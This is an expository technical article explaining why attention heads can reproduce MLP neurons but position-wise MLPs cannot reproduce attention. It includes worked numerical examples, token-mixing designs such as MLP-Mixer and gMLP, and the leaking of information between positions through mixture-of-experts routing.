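# Moving information between tokens: why attention can do an MLP's work but not the reverse, and what token-mixing MLPs show

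## How attention and MLP layers act on a sequence

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of items, such as the pieces of a text or the patches of an image. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models now use some version of it. A transformer alternates attention layers, which can move information between positions in the sequence, with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which are small fully connected networks that process each position separately.

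Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, proved that attention can reproduce an MLP layer for a common family of activation functions, while no stack of standard MLP layers can reproduce attention. Yet networks such as MLP-Mixer and gMLP do well on many tasks by applying MLPs along the sequence, where a transformer would use attention. Their success may mean that a network needs only some way to move information between positions, or that these tasks require little of what attention adds.

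### The table and the residual stream

At every stage of its computation, a transformer holds a table of numbers, X, with N rows and D columns. Each row is the vector for one position in the sequence, and its starting values come from the token at that position, which is a piece of text or an image patch. Each column is a channel, meaning one coordinate of those vectors. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (Taylor, 2024) uses as an example a version of the language model GPT-2 in which N can reach 1,024 and D is 768. Below, x_i stands for row i of X.

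Each layer computes a table the same size as X and adds it to X, so that X becomes X + layer(X). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, because what an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. Transformers also normalize the vectors, which rescales each row separately and moves no information between rows. The formulas here leave out normalization and constant (bias) terms.

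### The two formulas

An MLP layer computes

MLP(X) = α(X V1) V2

where V1 is a matrix with D rows and H columns, V2 has H rows and D columns, and α is a simple nonlinear function of one number, applied to every entry. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The hidden width H is often 4D; Vaswani and colleagues used D = 512 and H = 2,048. Row i of the result is α(x_i V1) V2, and no other row of X appears in it. Vaswani and colleagues describe the network as applied "to each position separately and identically", hence the name position-wise MLP.

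Newer designs change the inside of this network but keep that property. The gated MLP in the Llama models multiplies, entry by entry, two transformed copies of the same row (Dong, Noci and colleagues, 2025, *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*). Mixture-of-experts models have several MLPs and select among them for each token. That selection affects only which parameters compute the MLP's update (*Where is the Mind?*, 2026).

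An attention layer consists of several heads that run side by side and add their outputs to the residual stream. One head computes

head(X) = softmax(X W_QK X^T) X W_OV

where W_QK and W_OV are trained matrices with D rows and D columns, and X^T is X with rows and columns exchanged. The computation starts from the scores X W_QK X^T, a table of N by N numbers. The entry in row i and column j is x_i W_QK x_j^T, a measure of how well the vector at position j matches the vector at position i. The softmax exponentiates every score and divides by the sum of its row, which gives positive weights that add up to 1 along each row. These weights form the attention pattern, A. The head then multiplies every position's vector by W_OV and, for each position i, averages the results with the weights in row i of A.

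Practitioners store W_QK and W_OV in factored form. Huben and Morris show that, in the notation of Vaswani and colleagues, W_QK is W_Q W_K^T divided by the square root of the head's width, and W_OV is W_V W_O. The vectors x_i W_Q, x_i W_K and x_i W_V are the query, key and value of position i. The original model had eight heads of width 64 in each attention layer.

Attention moves information between positions and the MLP does not, because only attention multiplies X by a matrix on the left. Row i of A X is the sum over j of A_ij x_j, so multiplying on the left combines rows, which are positions. Row i of X W is x_i W, so multiplying on the right combines channels and keeps positions separate. Both of the MLP's matrices multiply on the right, and α acts on each entry separately. An attention head has W_OV on the right and A on the left. Taylor observes that the attention pattern is the only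 part of the network that acts along the sequence. Elhage and colleagues note that A determines which positions a head takes information from, while W_OV determines what it takes and where in the channels it puts it, so the two can be studied separately.

Language models learn to predict each next token, and training does this at all positions at once, so without a restriction position i could copy the answer from position i + 1. The causal mask prevents this by allowing each position to take information only from itself and earlier positions. Vaswani and colleagues implement it by setting the forbidden scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero, so every entry of A above the diagonal is zero. The weights for allowed connections are positive, though they may be tiny. Image classifiers usually have no causal mask, and neither does the half of the original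 translation model that processes the source sentence.

### A worked example

Suppose a sequence has three positions and two channels, with x_1 = (1, 0), x_2 = (0, 1) and x_3 = (1, 1). In the MLP, α is ReLU, V1 has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and V2 is the identity matrix. The MLP therefore returns two values for each position, the sum of its channels and the first channel minus the second, with negative values set to zero. In the head, W_OV is the identity matrix and W_QK is the identity matrix times the natural logarithm of 2, so the exponentiated score between two positions is 2 raised to the power of their dot product. The head uses the causal mask, which excludes nothing for the third position.

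At position 3 the exponentiated scores are 2, 2 and 4, so the weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. If the first position's vector changes from (1, 0) to (2, 0) and the others stay the same, the exponentiated scores become 4, 2 and 4.

| At position 3 | x_1 = (1, 0) | x_1 = (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| MLP output | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Attention weights on positions 1, 2, 3 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
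| Attention output | (0.75, 0.75) | (1.2, 0.6) |
| Attention output with the weights frozen at 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | (0.75, 0.75) | (1, 0.75) |

The MLP's output changes only at position 1, from (1, 1) to (2, 2). The head carries the change at position 1 to position 3 in two ways, as the last line of the table shows. With frozen weights, the larger vector at position 1 enters the same average as before, and only the first channel changes. When the head recomputes its weights, the second channel also falls, from 0.75 to 0.6, even though the second column of X has not changed. It falls because position 1 now has a larger share of the average, and positions 2 and 3 have less.

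In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) derive the general form of this split while building a tool that traces which parts of a prompt affect a language model's output. The derivative of a head's output with respect to an earlier position is a sum of two terms, one through that position's value and one through its key. Both terms are multiplied by the attention weight, so a position with weight zero has no first-order effect through that head. They extend the result to a whole stack of layers, with a proof checked in the Lean proof language. If no chain of attention links leads from one position to another, the derivative between them is zero, however many MLPs lie in between.

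MLP layers do respond to distant tokens once attention has delivered information from them. In the example, adding the head's output to the residual stream gives position 3 the vector (1.75, 1.75) before the change and (2.2, 1.6) after it. The same MLP then returns (3.5, 0) and (3.8, 0.6), respectively. A review of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), gives a similar description of trained models, in which attention mainly routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts.

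### Mixing positions, and computing the weights from the input

The example with frozen weights shows that a layer can mix positions without its mixing weights depending on the input. This distinction matters for every comparison between attention and its substitutes. *Hydra* (Hwang, Lahoti and colleagues, 2024) expresses many sequence models as an N × N matrix M that multiplies the sequence from the left. M can be the same for every input, or the network can compute it from each input X. Dong and colleagues use the same distinction in their experiments, comparing transformers to separate the effect of learned, token-dependent weights from that of "the mere presence of a mixing operation".

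| Kind of layer | Does it mix positions? | Does it compute its mixing weights from the input? |
|---|---|---|
| Position-wise MLP | No | It has none |
| Static mixing (MLP-Mixer, FNet) | Yes | No |
| Input-dependent mixing (attention, Mamba) | Yes | Yes |

FNet mixes positions with a Fourier transform, and Mamba is a state-space model, which passes a running summary along the sequence. Xu and colleagues note that in some recent hybrid language models, state-space layers replace some of the attention layers and also move information across positions. Attention is the only mixing operation in a standard transformer, but not in every current language model. Image models can also have input-dependent mixing without attention. *DynaMixer* (2022) presents an MLP-style network that generates its mixing matrix from the tokens without comparing them pair by pair.

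Whether a model's mixing weights depend on the input is separate from whether they are learned. Hè and Kabic (2023), in *A Unified View of Long-Sequence Models towards Modeling Million-Scale Dependencies*, sort models by both properties. MLP-Mixer learns its mixing weights in training and FNet's are fixed in advance, but both use the same weights for every input. In one of the variants that Dong and colleagues train, the query and key matrices stay at their random starting values, but the attention weights still depend on the input because X appears inside the softmax. Good results from that variant are evidence that a model can do without trained queries and keys, but they provide little evidence about static mixing.

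Papers differ on what they call data-dependent, or input-dependent. Hwang and colleagues point out that some papers call a model data-dependent when it multiplies the mixed result by an input-dependent gate, even if the mixing matrix itself is constant. Hè and Kabic count state-space models with fixed transition matrices as input-dependent, while Hwang and colleagues class S4, an early state-space model, as data-independent. The table above fits the narrower definition, in which the mixing weights themselves come from the input.

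Static mixing can be nonlinear. MLP-Mixer places a nonlinear function between two constant matrices, so the effect of one position on another can still vary with the input. Hè and Kabic merge the two matrices into one when they write out the model, which hides the nonlinearity. Causal masking doesn't depend on whether mixing is static or linear. *ResMLP* (2021) adapts a static mixing layer to machine translation by making its matrix triangular, so that no position receives anything from later ones.

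### Three networks called "MLP"

In a transformer, "MLP" means the position-wise MLP defined above, which takes one row of X and returns one row. It works for any number of positions, since the sizes of its weight matrices don't depend on N.

The token-mixing MLP takes a column instead. *MLP-Mixer* (Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) applies it to a table of image patches by channels. For each channel, the network receives N values, one per position, and returns N new values, using the same weights for every channel. Its matrices therefore multiply X from the left. Their size depends on N, so the network needs some adjustment to work on longer sequences.

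A flattened network joins all the rows into a single vector of N × D numbers and feeds it to an ordinary fully connected network. Any entry can then affect any other, with a separate weight for each pair. This requires many more weights. One of the models of Tolstikhin and colleagues has 196 positions and 768 channels. A single square weight matrix for that table would need about 590,000 entries if it acted on rows, about 38,000 if it acted on columns, and about 22.7 billion if it acted on the flattened vector. *Understanding MLP-Mixer as a Wide and Sparse MLP* (2023) shows that a token-mixing layer, written as a flattened network, is a huge matrix with one small block repeated along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

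Claims about what "MLPs" can do without attention depend on which network the author means. In *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2024) train a plain MLP, an MLP-Mixer and a transformer on problems where the model must infer a rule from examples in its input and apply it to a new case. With enough computation, all three come close to the best achievable error on the regression task, although the plain MLP falls behind on long inputs. The plain MLP receives the examples and the new case together. A stack of position-wise MLPs with one item at each position would receive only the new case at the last position, so it could not infer the rule.

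## Proof that the equivalence runs in one direction

The output of an MLP layer is the sum of contributions from its H hidden units, or neurons. Each neuron has one column of V1, written v, and one row of V2, written w. At position i it computes x = x_i v, applies the activation function, and adds α(x) w to the residual stream. The output of an attention layer is also a sum, taken over its heads. An attention layer can therefore reproduce an MLP layer if a single head can reproduce a single neuron.

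In a 2023 NeurIPS workshop paper, Huben and Morris prove that a head of width 1 is enough. The match is exact when α is SiLU, the function xσ(x), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the sigmoid, which rises from 0 to 1. SiLU is a smoothed version of ReLU, close to x for large positive x and close to zero for large negative x.

### Building a neuron from an attention head

The construction adds one bias position to the sequence and one channel to every vector. The new channel holds 1 at the bias position and 0 everywhere else, and the bias position holds 0 in all the original channels. A mask lets each position attend only to itself and to the bias position.

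1. W_QK has −v in its last column and zeros elsewhere. The score of position i with itself is therefore 0, and its score with the bias position is −x.
2. The softmax of 0 and −x gives a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−x)) = σ(x) on the position itself and the remainder, σ(−x), on the bias position.
3. W_OV is the product of v and w. It turns the position's own vector into x w and the bias position's vector into zero.
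4. The weighted average is σ(x) · x w + σ(−x) · 0, which equals SiLU(x) w.

The nonlinearity comes from the softmax, since a softmax over two scores is a sigmoid of their difference. A head of width 1 suffices because the matrices W_QK and W_OV each have rank 1.

In the earlier worked example, an MLP neuron sums the two channels, so x = 2 at position 3, where the vector is (1, 1). With the extra channel, that vector becomes (1, 1, 0), and the bias position's vector is (0, 0, 1). Position 3's attention scores are 0 for itself and −2 for the bias position, so the softmax weights are 0.881 and 0.119. Its own value is 2 and the bias position's is 0, so the head outputs 0.881 × 2 = 1.762, which equals SiLU(2).

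This calculation does not use positions 1 and 2, because the mask excludes them, and the bias position holds the same constants whatever the text is. The construction therefore turns off the mixing between tokens that distinguishes attention from an MLP, and keeps only the softmax as a source of nonlinearity. The mask is compatible with the causal mask as long as the bias position comes first in the sequence.

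Ordinary transformers have no mask of this kind. Huben and Morris therefore prove that a head can encode any masking pattern in its weight matrices, with arbitrarily small error. In the version Huben programmed, each position gets its own channel, and W_QK uses these channels to add a large constant to the permitted scores, so every other position gets a weight near zero. On random matrices with 20 positions and 30 channels, the largest errors were around 10^(−13). The model's original heads need a similar adjustment to make them ignore the bias position.

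The construction also relies on skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output, giving X + layer(X). The new heads output zeros at the bias position, so this addition passes the bias vector to the next layer unchanged. Without it, the bias position would hold zeros after one layer. Both scores in the next layer would then be 0, both weights would be one half, and each head would return x/2, a linear function.

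Huben and Morris also show that attention heads can carry out the linear maps and the activation function of an MLP as separate steps. The head for the activation function outputs −xσ(−x), and the skip connection adds x to give xσ(x). For x = 2, that is 2 − 0.238 = 1.762. An MLP layer built this way needs three attention layers and extra channels to store the hidden values between them.

### Cost and accuracy

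Replacing an MLP layer with attention takes one head per neuron, far more than an attention layer normally has. Each MLP layer in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 49,152 neurons, four times the model's 12,288 channels, so replacing one takes 49,152 heads. An ordinary attention layer in GPT-3 has 96. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the replacement takes 3,072 heads, compared with 12 in an ordinary attention layer.

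The parameter count grows much less. A head of width 1 stores four vectors (one each for query, key, value and output), while a neuron stores two. Most of the waste is in the attention patterns. With GPT-3's 2,048 positions and the bias position, a standard implementation would compute about 4.2 million scores for each head, and the mask would discard all but about 0.1 percent of them. Storing the mask in the weights also widens the residual stream from 12,288 to 14,337 channels and requires a W_QK of much higher rank than GPT-3's heads can represent with their width of 128.

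Huben mainly wanted to help people understand trained models, and speed was secondary. Elhage and colleagues had made progress on attention-only transformers but reported much less success with MLP layers. Converting the MLPs to attention would in principle let researchers apply the same methods to them. However, 99.8 percent of the heads in each converted GPT-3 layer would imitate neurons, so an analyst would have as many units to explain as before.

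GPT-3 uses the activation function GeLU, which the construction can only approximate. GeLU is x times the normal distribution's cumulative probability at x, and is close to xσ(1.702x). A head computes this approximation if its score with the bias position is −1.702x instead of −x. The error is at most 0.0203. At x = 2, for example, GeLU is 1.954 and the head returns 1.936. Every neuron can introduce such an error, and Huben did not test how the errors build up over many layers.

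For ReLU, the error can be made as small as we like, because xσ(kx) approaches ReLU as k grows, with a maximum error of about 0.28/k. A head that multiplies its score by 100 therefore has an error of at most 0.003.

### Gated MLPs

Many current language models use neither SiLU nor GeLU in this simple form. All the models in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), for instance, use a gated MLP called SwiGLU. Ge (2026), in *ParGLU*, writes it as

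[SiLU(X W_G) ⊙ X W_V] W_O

where ⊙ multiplies two tables entry by entry. Each hidden unit computes two numbers from the vector at its position, a = g·x and b = u·x, where x now stands for the whole vector and g and u are columns of W_G and W_V. The unit then returns SiLU(a) b, which is aσ(a)b.

The attention head above can use different vectors for its score and its value. If the score with the bias position is −g·x and the value is u·x, the head returns σ(a)b, where a = g·x and b = u·x. This is exactly the original gated linear unit of 2017, which uses a sigmoid gate. SwiGLU also multiplies by a, which changes both the size and the sign of the result.

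| | a = 2, b = 3 | a = −2, b = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One attention head, σ(a)b | 2.642 | 0.358 |
| One SwiGLU unit, aσ(a)b | 5.285 | −0.715 |

More heads would not make the match exact. A head's output is an average of values, each a linear function of an input vector, so it grows at most linearly with the largest input vector. The same is true of any stack of attention layers with skip connections. SwiGLU grows with the square of its input when a is large and positive, because a and b both grow. Ge points out a related difference near zero, where SwiGLU's leading term is a product of two projections of the input, while the sigmoid-gated unit's is b/2, which is linear.

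Attention heads can still approximate a SwiGLU unit when the inputs stay within a bounded range, as they do after normalization. Two heads can multiply a pair of numbers s and b. One has the score −εs with the bias position and the value 2b/ε, and the other has the score εs and the value −2b/ε, for small ε. Their outputs add up to (2b/ε) tanh(εs/2), which approaches sb as ε shrinks. An earlier head can supply s = SiLU(a) through a spare channel, so three heads in two layers approximate one SwiGLU unit. With ε = 0.1, a = 2 and b = 3, they return 5.271, while the exact value is 5.285.

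*Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion through a broader theorem. The paper shows that two attention layers, with linear maps but no MLP, can approximate any continuous sequence-to-sequence function on a closed and bounded set of inputs. The method also adds constants to the input, in this case evenly spaced anchor values across the range of a clipped linear function. The softmax puts nearly all its weight on the anchor closest to the right answer. With p anchors, the error from the spacing is the width of the range divided by p. The theorem covers SwiGLU layers because they are continuous, but it guarantees only an approximation, whereas Huben and Morris copy each SiLU neuron exactly.

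### Why position-wise MLPs cannot reproduce attention

Before the paper appeared, Huben described the construction in two posts on an online forum in 2023. One reader misread the result and suggested emphasizing that any self-attention layer has an equivalent fully connected MLP. Huben replied that he had shown the opposite, that any MLP layer can be converted into an attention layer, and that he claimed no construction from attention to MLPs. The reader agreed and attributed the mistake to skimming.

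No such construction exists for position-wise MLPs. Let X and X′ be two inputs that have the same vector x_i at position i but differ elsewhere. An MLP layer's output at position i depends only on x_i, so it is the same for both inputs. Skip connections and normalization also act on each position separately, and position encodings depend on i and not on the tokens, so none of these can introduce a difference at position i.

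The vectors at position i therefore still agree after one layer. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, so however wide or deep the network is, its output at position i is a function of x_i and i alone. This also holds for gated MLPs, because both of the numbers they multiply come from the same row.

An attention head's output at one position can depend on the input at another. In the earlier worked example, changing only the input at position 1 moved the head's output at position 3 from (0.75, 0.75) to (1.2, 0.6). A stack of position-wise MLPs must return the same vector at position 3 in both cases, because the input there is unchanged. The two correct outputs are 0.474 apart, so the stack is wrong by at least 0.237 on one of them. Adding neurons cannot lower this bound, so the stack can neither match the head exactly nor approximate it arbitrarily closely. By contrast, adding heads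 does reduce the error when attention approximates SwiGLU.

Work on what transformers can represent depends on the same fact. Kajitsuka and Sato (2023) study contextual mappings in *Are Transformers with One Layer Self-Attention Using Low-Rank Weight Matrices Universal Approximators?* A contextual mapping gives the vector at each position a value that identifies both the token there and the sequence around it. If the same token occurs in two sequences with different sets of tokens, the mapping must give it a different value in each. A position-wise network whose input is the token's vector gives it the same value in both, so no such network can be a contextual mapping, however large it is.

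Kajitsuka and Sato prove that a single softmax attention head with rank-1 weight matrices can produce a contextual mapping if no token repeats within a sequence and different tokens' vectors are far enough apart. One attention layer with a position-wise network before and after it can then approximate any continuous function that treats all positions alike, on a closed and bounded set of inputs. An earlier proof, in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (2019), likewise uses attention layers to gather context into each position's vector and token-wise feed-forward layers to map each vector to the required output.

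### Copying the previous token

A stack of position-wise MLPs can do no better than chance on some simple tasks. Suppose each token in a sequence is drawn independently from V equally likely tokens, and at every position after the first the network must output the previous token. The stack receives only the current token and possibly its position number, neither of which contains any information about the previous token. Any answer it gives is therefore correct with probability 1/V, so with 1,000 possible tokens its expected accuracy is 0.1 percent. The lowest perplexity it can reach is V, which it gets by assigning every token the same probability.

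More training data doesn't help, because the limit comes from what the network receives at each position. A very large MLP can memorize a different answer for every pair of token and position number, but each answer will still be right only one time in V.

One attention head can copy the previous token almost perfectly. If each position has its own channel, W_QK can give position i a score of 20 with position i − 1 and 0 with every other position. Among 2,048 positions, the weight on the previous one is then 0.999996. W_OV copies that position's token into spare channels, where the output layer can read it. The attention pattern is the same for every sequence, so the task requires mixing across positions, but the mixing weights don't need to depend on the tokens.

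In real text, neighboring tokens are related, so an MLP-only network can do better than 1/V. Elhage and colleagues analyze the simplest case, a language model with no layers, which turns each token's vector directly into a prediction. This model cannot move information between tokens, so the best it can do is learn how often each token follows another, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Adding position-wise MLPs could make those frequencies more accurate and adjust them for the token's position, but it could not make the prediction after "Barack" depend on the words before it.

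### Exceptions

The impossibility argument does not apply to flattened networks or token-mixing MLPs, since neither processes each position separately. The forum reader could have meant a flattened network by "fully connected MLP".

Some attention heads do have a position-wise equivalent. If a head attends only to its own position, its attention pattern is the identity matrix and it computes X W_OV, a linear map of each row. An MLP can reproduce that map exactly, because SiLU(z) − SiLU(−z) = z, and the same identity holds for ReLU and GeLU. Two neurons suffice for each dimension of the head, so 256 are enough for a head of width 128. Under a causal mask, every head behaves this way at the first position, because that position can attend only to itself.

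The heads in Huben and Morris's construction also have position-wise equivalents, since each one is a copy of a neuron. Training might produce heads that come close to having such equivalents. Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend mainly to the present token and may delete information from the residual stream. An MLP could replace such a head to the extent that it ignores other positions. Whether a particular head has a position-wise substitute depends on what its weights do on actual inputs, so we can't determine it from the general argument.

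Mixture-of-experts layers are a more serious exception because some of them let positions interact outside attention. Their MLPs are called experts, and a router decides which experts process each token. In the usual scheme, token-choice routing, the router scores every expert for a token and keeps the few with the highest scores. As *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) notes, this selection uses only the token's own representation. The selection and the experts' outputs therefore depend on x_i alone, and the proof applies unchanged. It covers the models in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, which use token-choice routing and never drop a token because an expert is full.

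Other systems limit how many tokens an expert may process, to spread the work evenly over the hardware. *OpenMoE* (2024) explains that later tokens are dropped if earlier ones have already filled the expert. Suppose an expert accepts at most two tokens, and a text begins with three line breaks that the router sends to that expert. The third line break gets no update from it. If the first token is instead a word that goes to another expert, the third token does get the update. The third token's vector entering the layer is the same in both cases, but the layer's outputs at that position no longer agree.

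This channel carries little information, since it reveals only whether a token's chosen experts were already full. *OpenMoE* found that experts dropped few tokens on ordinary pretraining data but many later tokens on instruction-following data, which overloaded some experts. The limit may also apply only during inference. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) imposes one then to reduce delays, and one of the rules it considers drops later tokens once earlier ones have filled an expert.

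Expert-choice routing creates a much larger channel. Each expert selects its highest-scoring tokens, so whether it selects a given token depends on the scores of all the others. *Mixture-of-Depths* (2024), which uses the same kind of selection to decide which tokens a layer processes, points out that the choice depends on tokens that come later in the sequence. A language model doesn't have those tokens when it generates text, but during training the choice can reveal them.

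Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, calculated how much information the choice could reveal. If each token goes to an average of two experts out of 16, the pattern of assignments can carry about 5.6 bits per token in one layer, or more than 50 bits over nine layers. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 15 bits, so the assignments could carry enough information to identify the next token exactly at each position.

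They also found signs that a model used this channel. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model in which the experts chose tokens from groups of 512, small enough for neighboring tokens to compete directly. The training loss fell abnormally, by about 10 percent. When they shuffled the tokens before grouping them, which separated neighboring tokens into different groups, the abnormal drop disappeared. Information was passing between positions through the router, even though every expert in these layers is a position-wise MLP.

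Designers of language models have good reason to close this channel, because a model that relies on it in training can't use it when generating text. *Mixture of Tokens* (2023) merges several tokens before an expert processes them, but draws each group from different sequences so that no token can leak information to another position in its own text. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the flexible workload of expert choice but has each expert accept any token whose score exceeds a fixed threshold, estimated from earlier batches. A token's route then depends only on its own vector and that threshold, so the layer is position-wise again.

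## How token-mixing MLPs are built

Token-mixing MLPs escape the impossibility proof because their input is a column of the table, which contains one number from every position.

A single matrix acting on columns can solve the copying task that position-wise MLPs cannot. Let W be an N × N matrix with −1 on the diagonal, 1 just below it and 0 elsewhere. Row i of W X is then x_{i−1} − x_i, and adding it to the residual stream leaves x_{i−1} at position i. The output layer can always read the previous token from that vector.

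### MLP-Mixer

Tolstikhin and colleagues designed MLP-Mixer to classify images. The model cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector with the same linear map, and passes the resulting table through a stack of layers. Leaving out normalization and biases as before, each layer computes

U = X + W2 α(W1 X)

Y = U + α(U V1) V2

where α is GELU. The second equation is the usual position-wise MLP. The first applies the same kind of network to the transposed table. W1 has M rows and N columns, and W2 has N rows and M columns. The published code swaps the table's two dimensions, calls the same MLP function that it uses for channels, and swaps them back.

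A single layer lets any entry of the table influence any other. For example, the first equation carries information from position 1 to position 3 within channel 1, and the second equation then carries it from channel 1 to channel 2 at position 3.

Mixer-B/16, the base-sized model with patches of 16 × 16 pixels, has 196 positions, 768 channels and a token-mixing width M of 384. Each layer's two token-mixing matrices therefore have 2 × 196 × 384 = 150,528 weights, compared with about 4.7 million in the layer's channel-mixing MLP. Over all 12 layers, token mixing accounts for 1.8 million of the model's 59 million parameters, or about 3 percent. An attention layer with 768 channels would normally have about 2.4 million weights, nearly 16 times as many as one token-mixing MLP.

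The number is this small because all 768 channels share the same two matrices. Convolutional networks that process channels separately normally use a different filter for each. Giving every channel its own token-mixing MLP would take about 116 million weights per layer. Tolstikhin and colleagues tried this and saw no noticeable improvement. *Rethinking Token-Mixing MLP for MLP-based Vision Backbone* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to overfitting, since so many weights can easily memorize the training images.

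Sharing one token-mixing matrix across all channels may even help. If the input's tokens and channels are flattened into a single vector, the equivalent weight matrix has only one nonzero weight in every 768. *Understanding MLP-Mixer as a Wide and Sparse MLP* compares Mixers with MLPs in which a random mask sets most weights to zero. Both kinds of network had lower test error when they were made wider and sparser with the same number of connections, although the randomly masked MLPs stopped improving at the largest widths.

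Because the channels share token-mixing weights, they all move between positions in the same way. In the copying example, the whole vector shifts by one position. An attention head can use W_OV to copy only a few channels, but a Mixer layer has to arrange its channels before or after the token-mixing step to get a similar result.

### gMLP and the spatial gating unit

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Pay Attention to MLPs*, put the mixing inside the position-wise MLP. Their network, gMLP, is a stack of blocks that each compute

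Y = X + s(α(X V1)) V2

Without s, this would be an ordinary MLP layer with its skip connection. The function s, the spatial gating unit, is the only place where positions interact ("spatial" here refers to the sequence). It takes the hidden table Z = α(X V1), splits its channels into two halves, Z1 and Z2, and computes

s(Z) = Z1 ⊙ (W Z2 + b)

W is an N × N matrix, and b contains one number for each position, which the unit adds to every channel at that position. W and b are the same for every input. In one of the language models, X has 512 channels and Z has 3,072, so each half of Z has 1,536. gMLP needs no separate channel-mixing layer because V1 and V2 already mix the channels.

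Training starts with W close to zero and every entry of b equal to 1. The expression in parentheses is then close to 1 everywhere, so s(Z) is approximately Z1 and the block processes each position almost independently. Positions begin to interact only as training moves W away from zero. Liu, Dai and colleagues found this initialization critical for stable training.

Suppose there are three positions and Z has two channels, so that Z1 and Z2 have one each. Let Z2 hold the values 2, 4 and 1 at the three positions, let the third row of W be (0.5, 0.25, 0), and let b be 1. The gate at position 3 is

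0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 + 0 × 1 + 1 = 3

If Z1 is 2 at position 3, the unit returns 6 there. At the start of training, when W is zero, it would have returned 2. If the value of Z2 at position 1 then rises from 2 to 4, the gate rises from 3 to 4, and the effect on position 3 depends on the value of Z1 there.

| Z1 at position 3 | Output with gate 3 | Output with gate 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
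| 2 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 12 | 3 |

A purely linear layer, W Z2 + b, would change by 1 in all three cases.

### Second-order and third-order interactions

Each term the gate brings in from another position multiplies two entries of Z, one from the receiving position and one from the sending position. In the example, position 1 contributes 2 × 0.5 × 2, where 0.5 is a trained weight and both 2s come from the input. Liu, Dai and colleagues call these second-order interactions. At position i, an attention head without its softmax returns the sum over j of (x_i W_QK x_j^T) x_j W_OV. Each term multiplies three quantities from the input, x_i once and x_j twice, so the interactions are third-order. Doubling all inputs therefore multiplies the gating unit's output by 4, if b is zero, and the softmax-free head's output by 8.

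A deep network is not limited to the order of a single layer. A second gating unit multiplies quantities that already contain products, so orders add up from layer to layer. Within one layer, however, the missing factor means that the input cannot change the relative weights of other positions. The value of Z1 at position 3 scales everything that arrives from other positions by the same amount. Position 1 has a weight of 0.5 and position 2 a weight of 0.25, so a unit of Z2 at position 1 always counts twice as much as a unit at position 2. In attention this ratio can change. In the earlier worked example, changing the vector at position 1 turned two equal weights of 0.25 into 0.4 and 0.2.

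Adding another gate does not remove this restriction entirely. Hyena, an attention-free sequence model, has one gate before the mixing and another after it. *Native Multi-Dimensional Subquadratic Operators via Input Dependent Long Convolutions* (2026) explains that such a layer can produce only separable attention matrices. The effective weight from position j to position i is a term that depends on the distance between them, multiplied by one factor from each token. The factor from the token at j can therefore increase or decrease that token's influence, but only by the same factor for every receiving position.

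### What stays the same for every input

MLP-Mixer and gMLP both use static mixing, but the effect of one token on another can still vary, as the gating example shows. In MLP-Mixer, the variation comes from the activation function. Suppose a hidden unit computes ReLU(x_1 − x_2) in some channel and adds the result at position 3 (MLP-Mixer uses GELU, but ReLU keeps the numbers simple). Raising x_1 from 1 to 2 raises the output by 1 if x_2 is 0, but has no effect if x_2 is 5, because the unit stays at zero.

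ResMLP replaces the two matrices and activation function in Mixer's mixing step with one N × N matrix, so a given change at position 1 always has the same direct effect on position 3, apart from normalization. The position-wise MLPs between the mixing steps supply the nonlinearity. According to Yu and colleagues, this simpler form performs about as well as Mixer's on images.

*HyperMLP* (2026) shows that attention can also be written as a two-layer MLP. At position i, the first weight matrix, W_QK X^T, maps the input x_i to one hidden value for each position. The softmax is the activation function, and the second weight matrix, X W_OV, maps the hidden values to the output. Both matrices contain X, so the MLP's weights change with the text.

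### Sequence length and absolute positions

W1 has one column for each position, and gMLP's W has one row and one column for each. A model trained with 196 positions therefore has no weights for a 197th. This causes little trouble with images, which can all have the same size, but sentences and recordings vary in length. The usual remedy is to pad every sequence to a maximum length. *MLP-ASR* (2022), which adapts gMLP to speech recognition, points out that the model still cannot handle recordings longer than the maximum chosen in training.

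Tolstikhin and colleagues enlarged a trained Mixer to handle higher-resolution images. Going from 224 to 448 pixels per side raises the number of patches from 196 to 784. They divided the larger image into quarters, widened the token-mixing hidden layer from 384 to 1,536, and placed four copies of each old matrix along the diagonal of a new one. All other weights start at zero, so the quarters exchange no information through the token-mixing MLPs until further training changes those zeros. Each layer's two token-mixing matrices together hold about 2.4 million weights, 16 times as many as before. The method works only when the side length grows by a whole-number factor.

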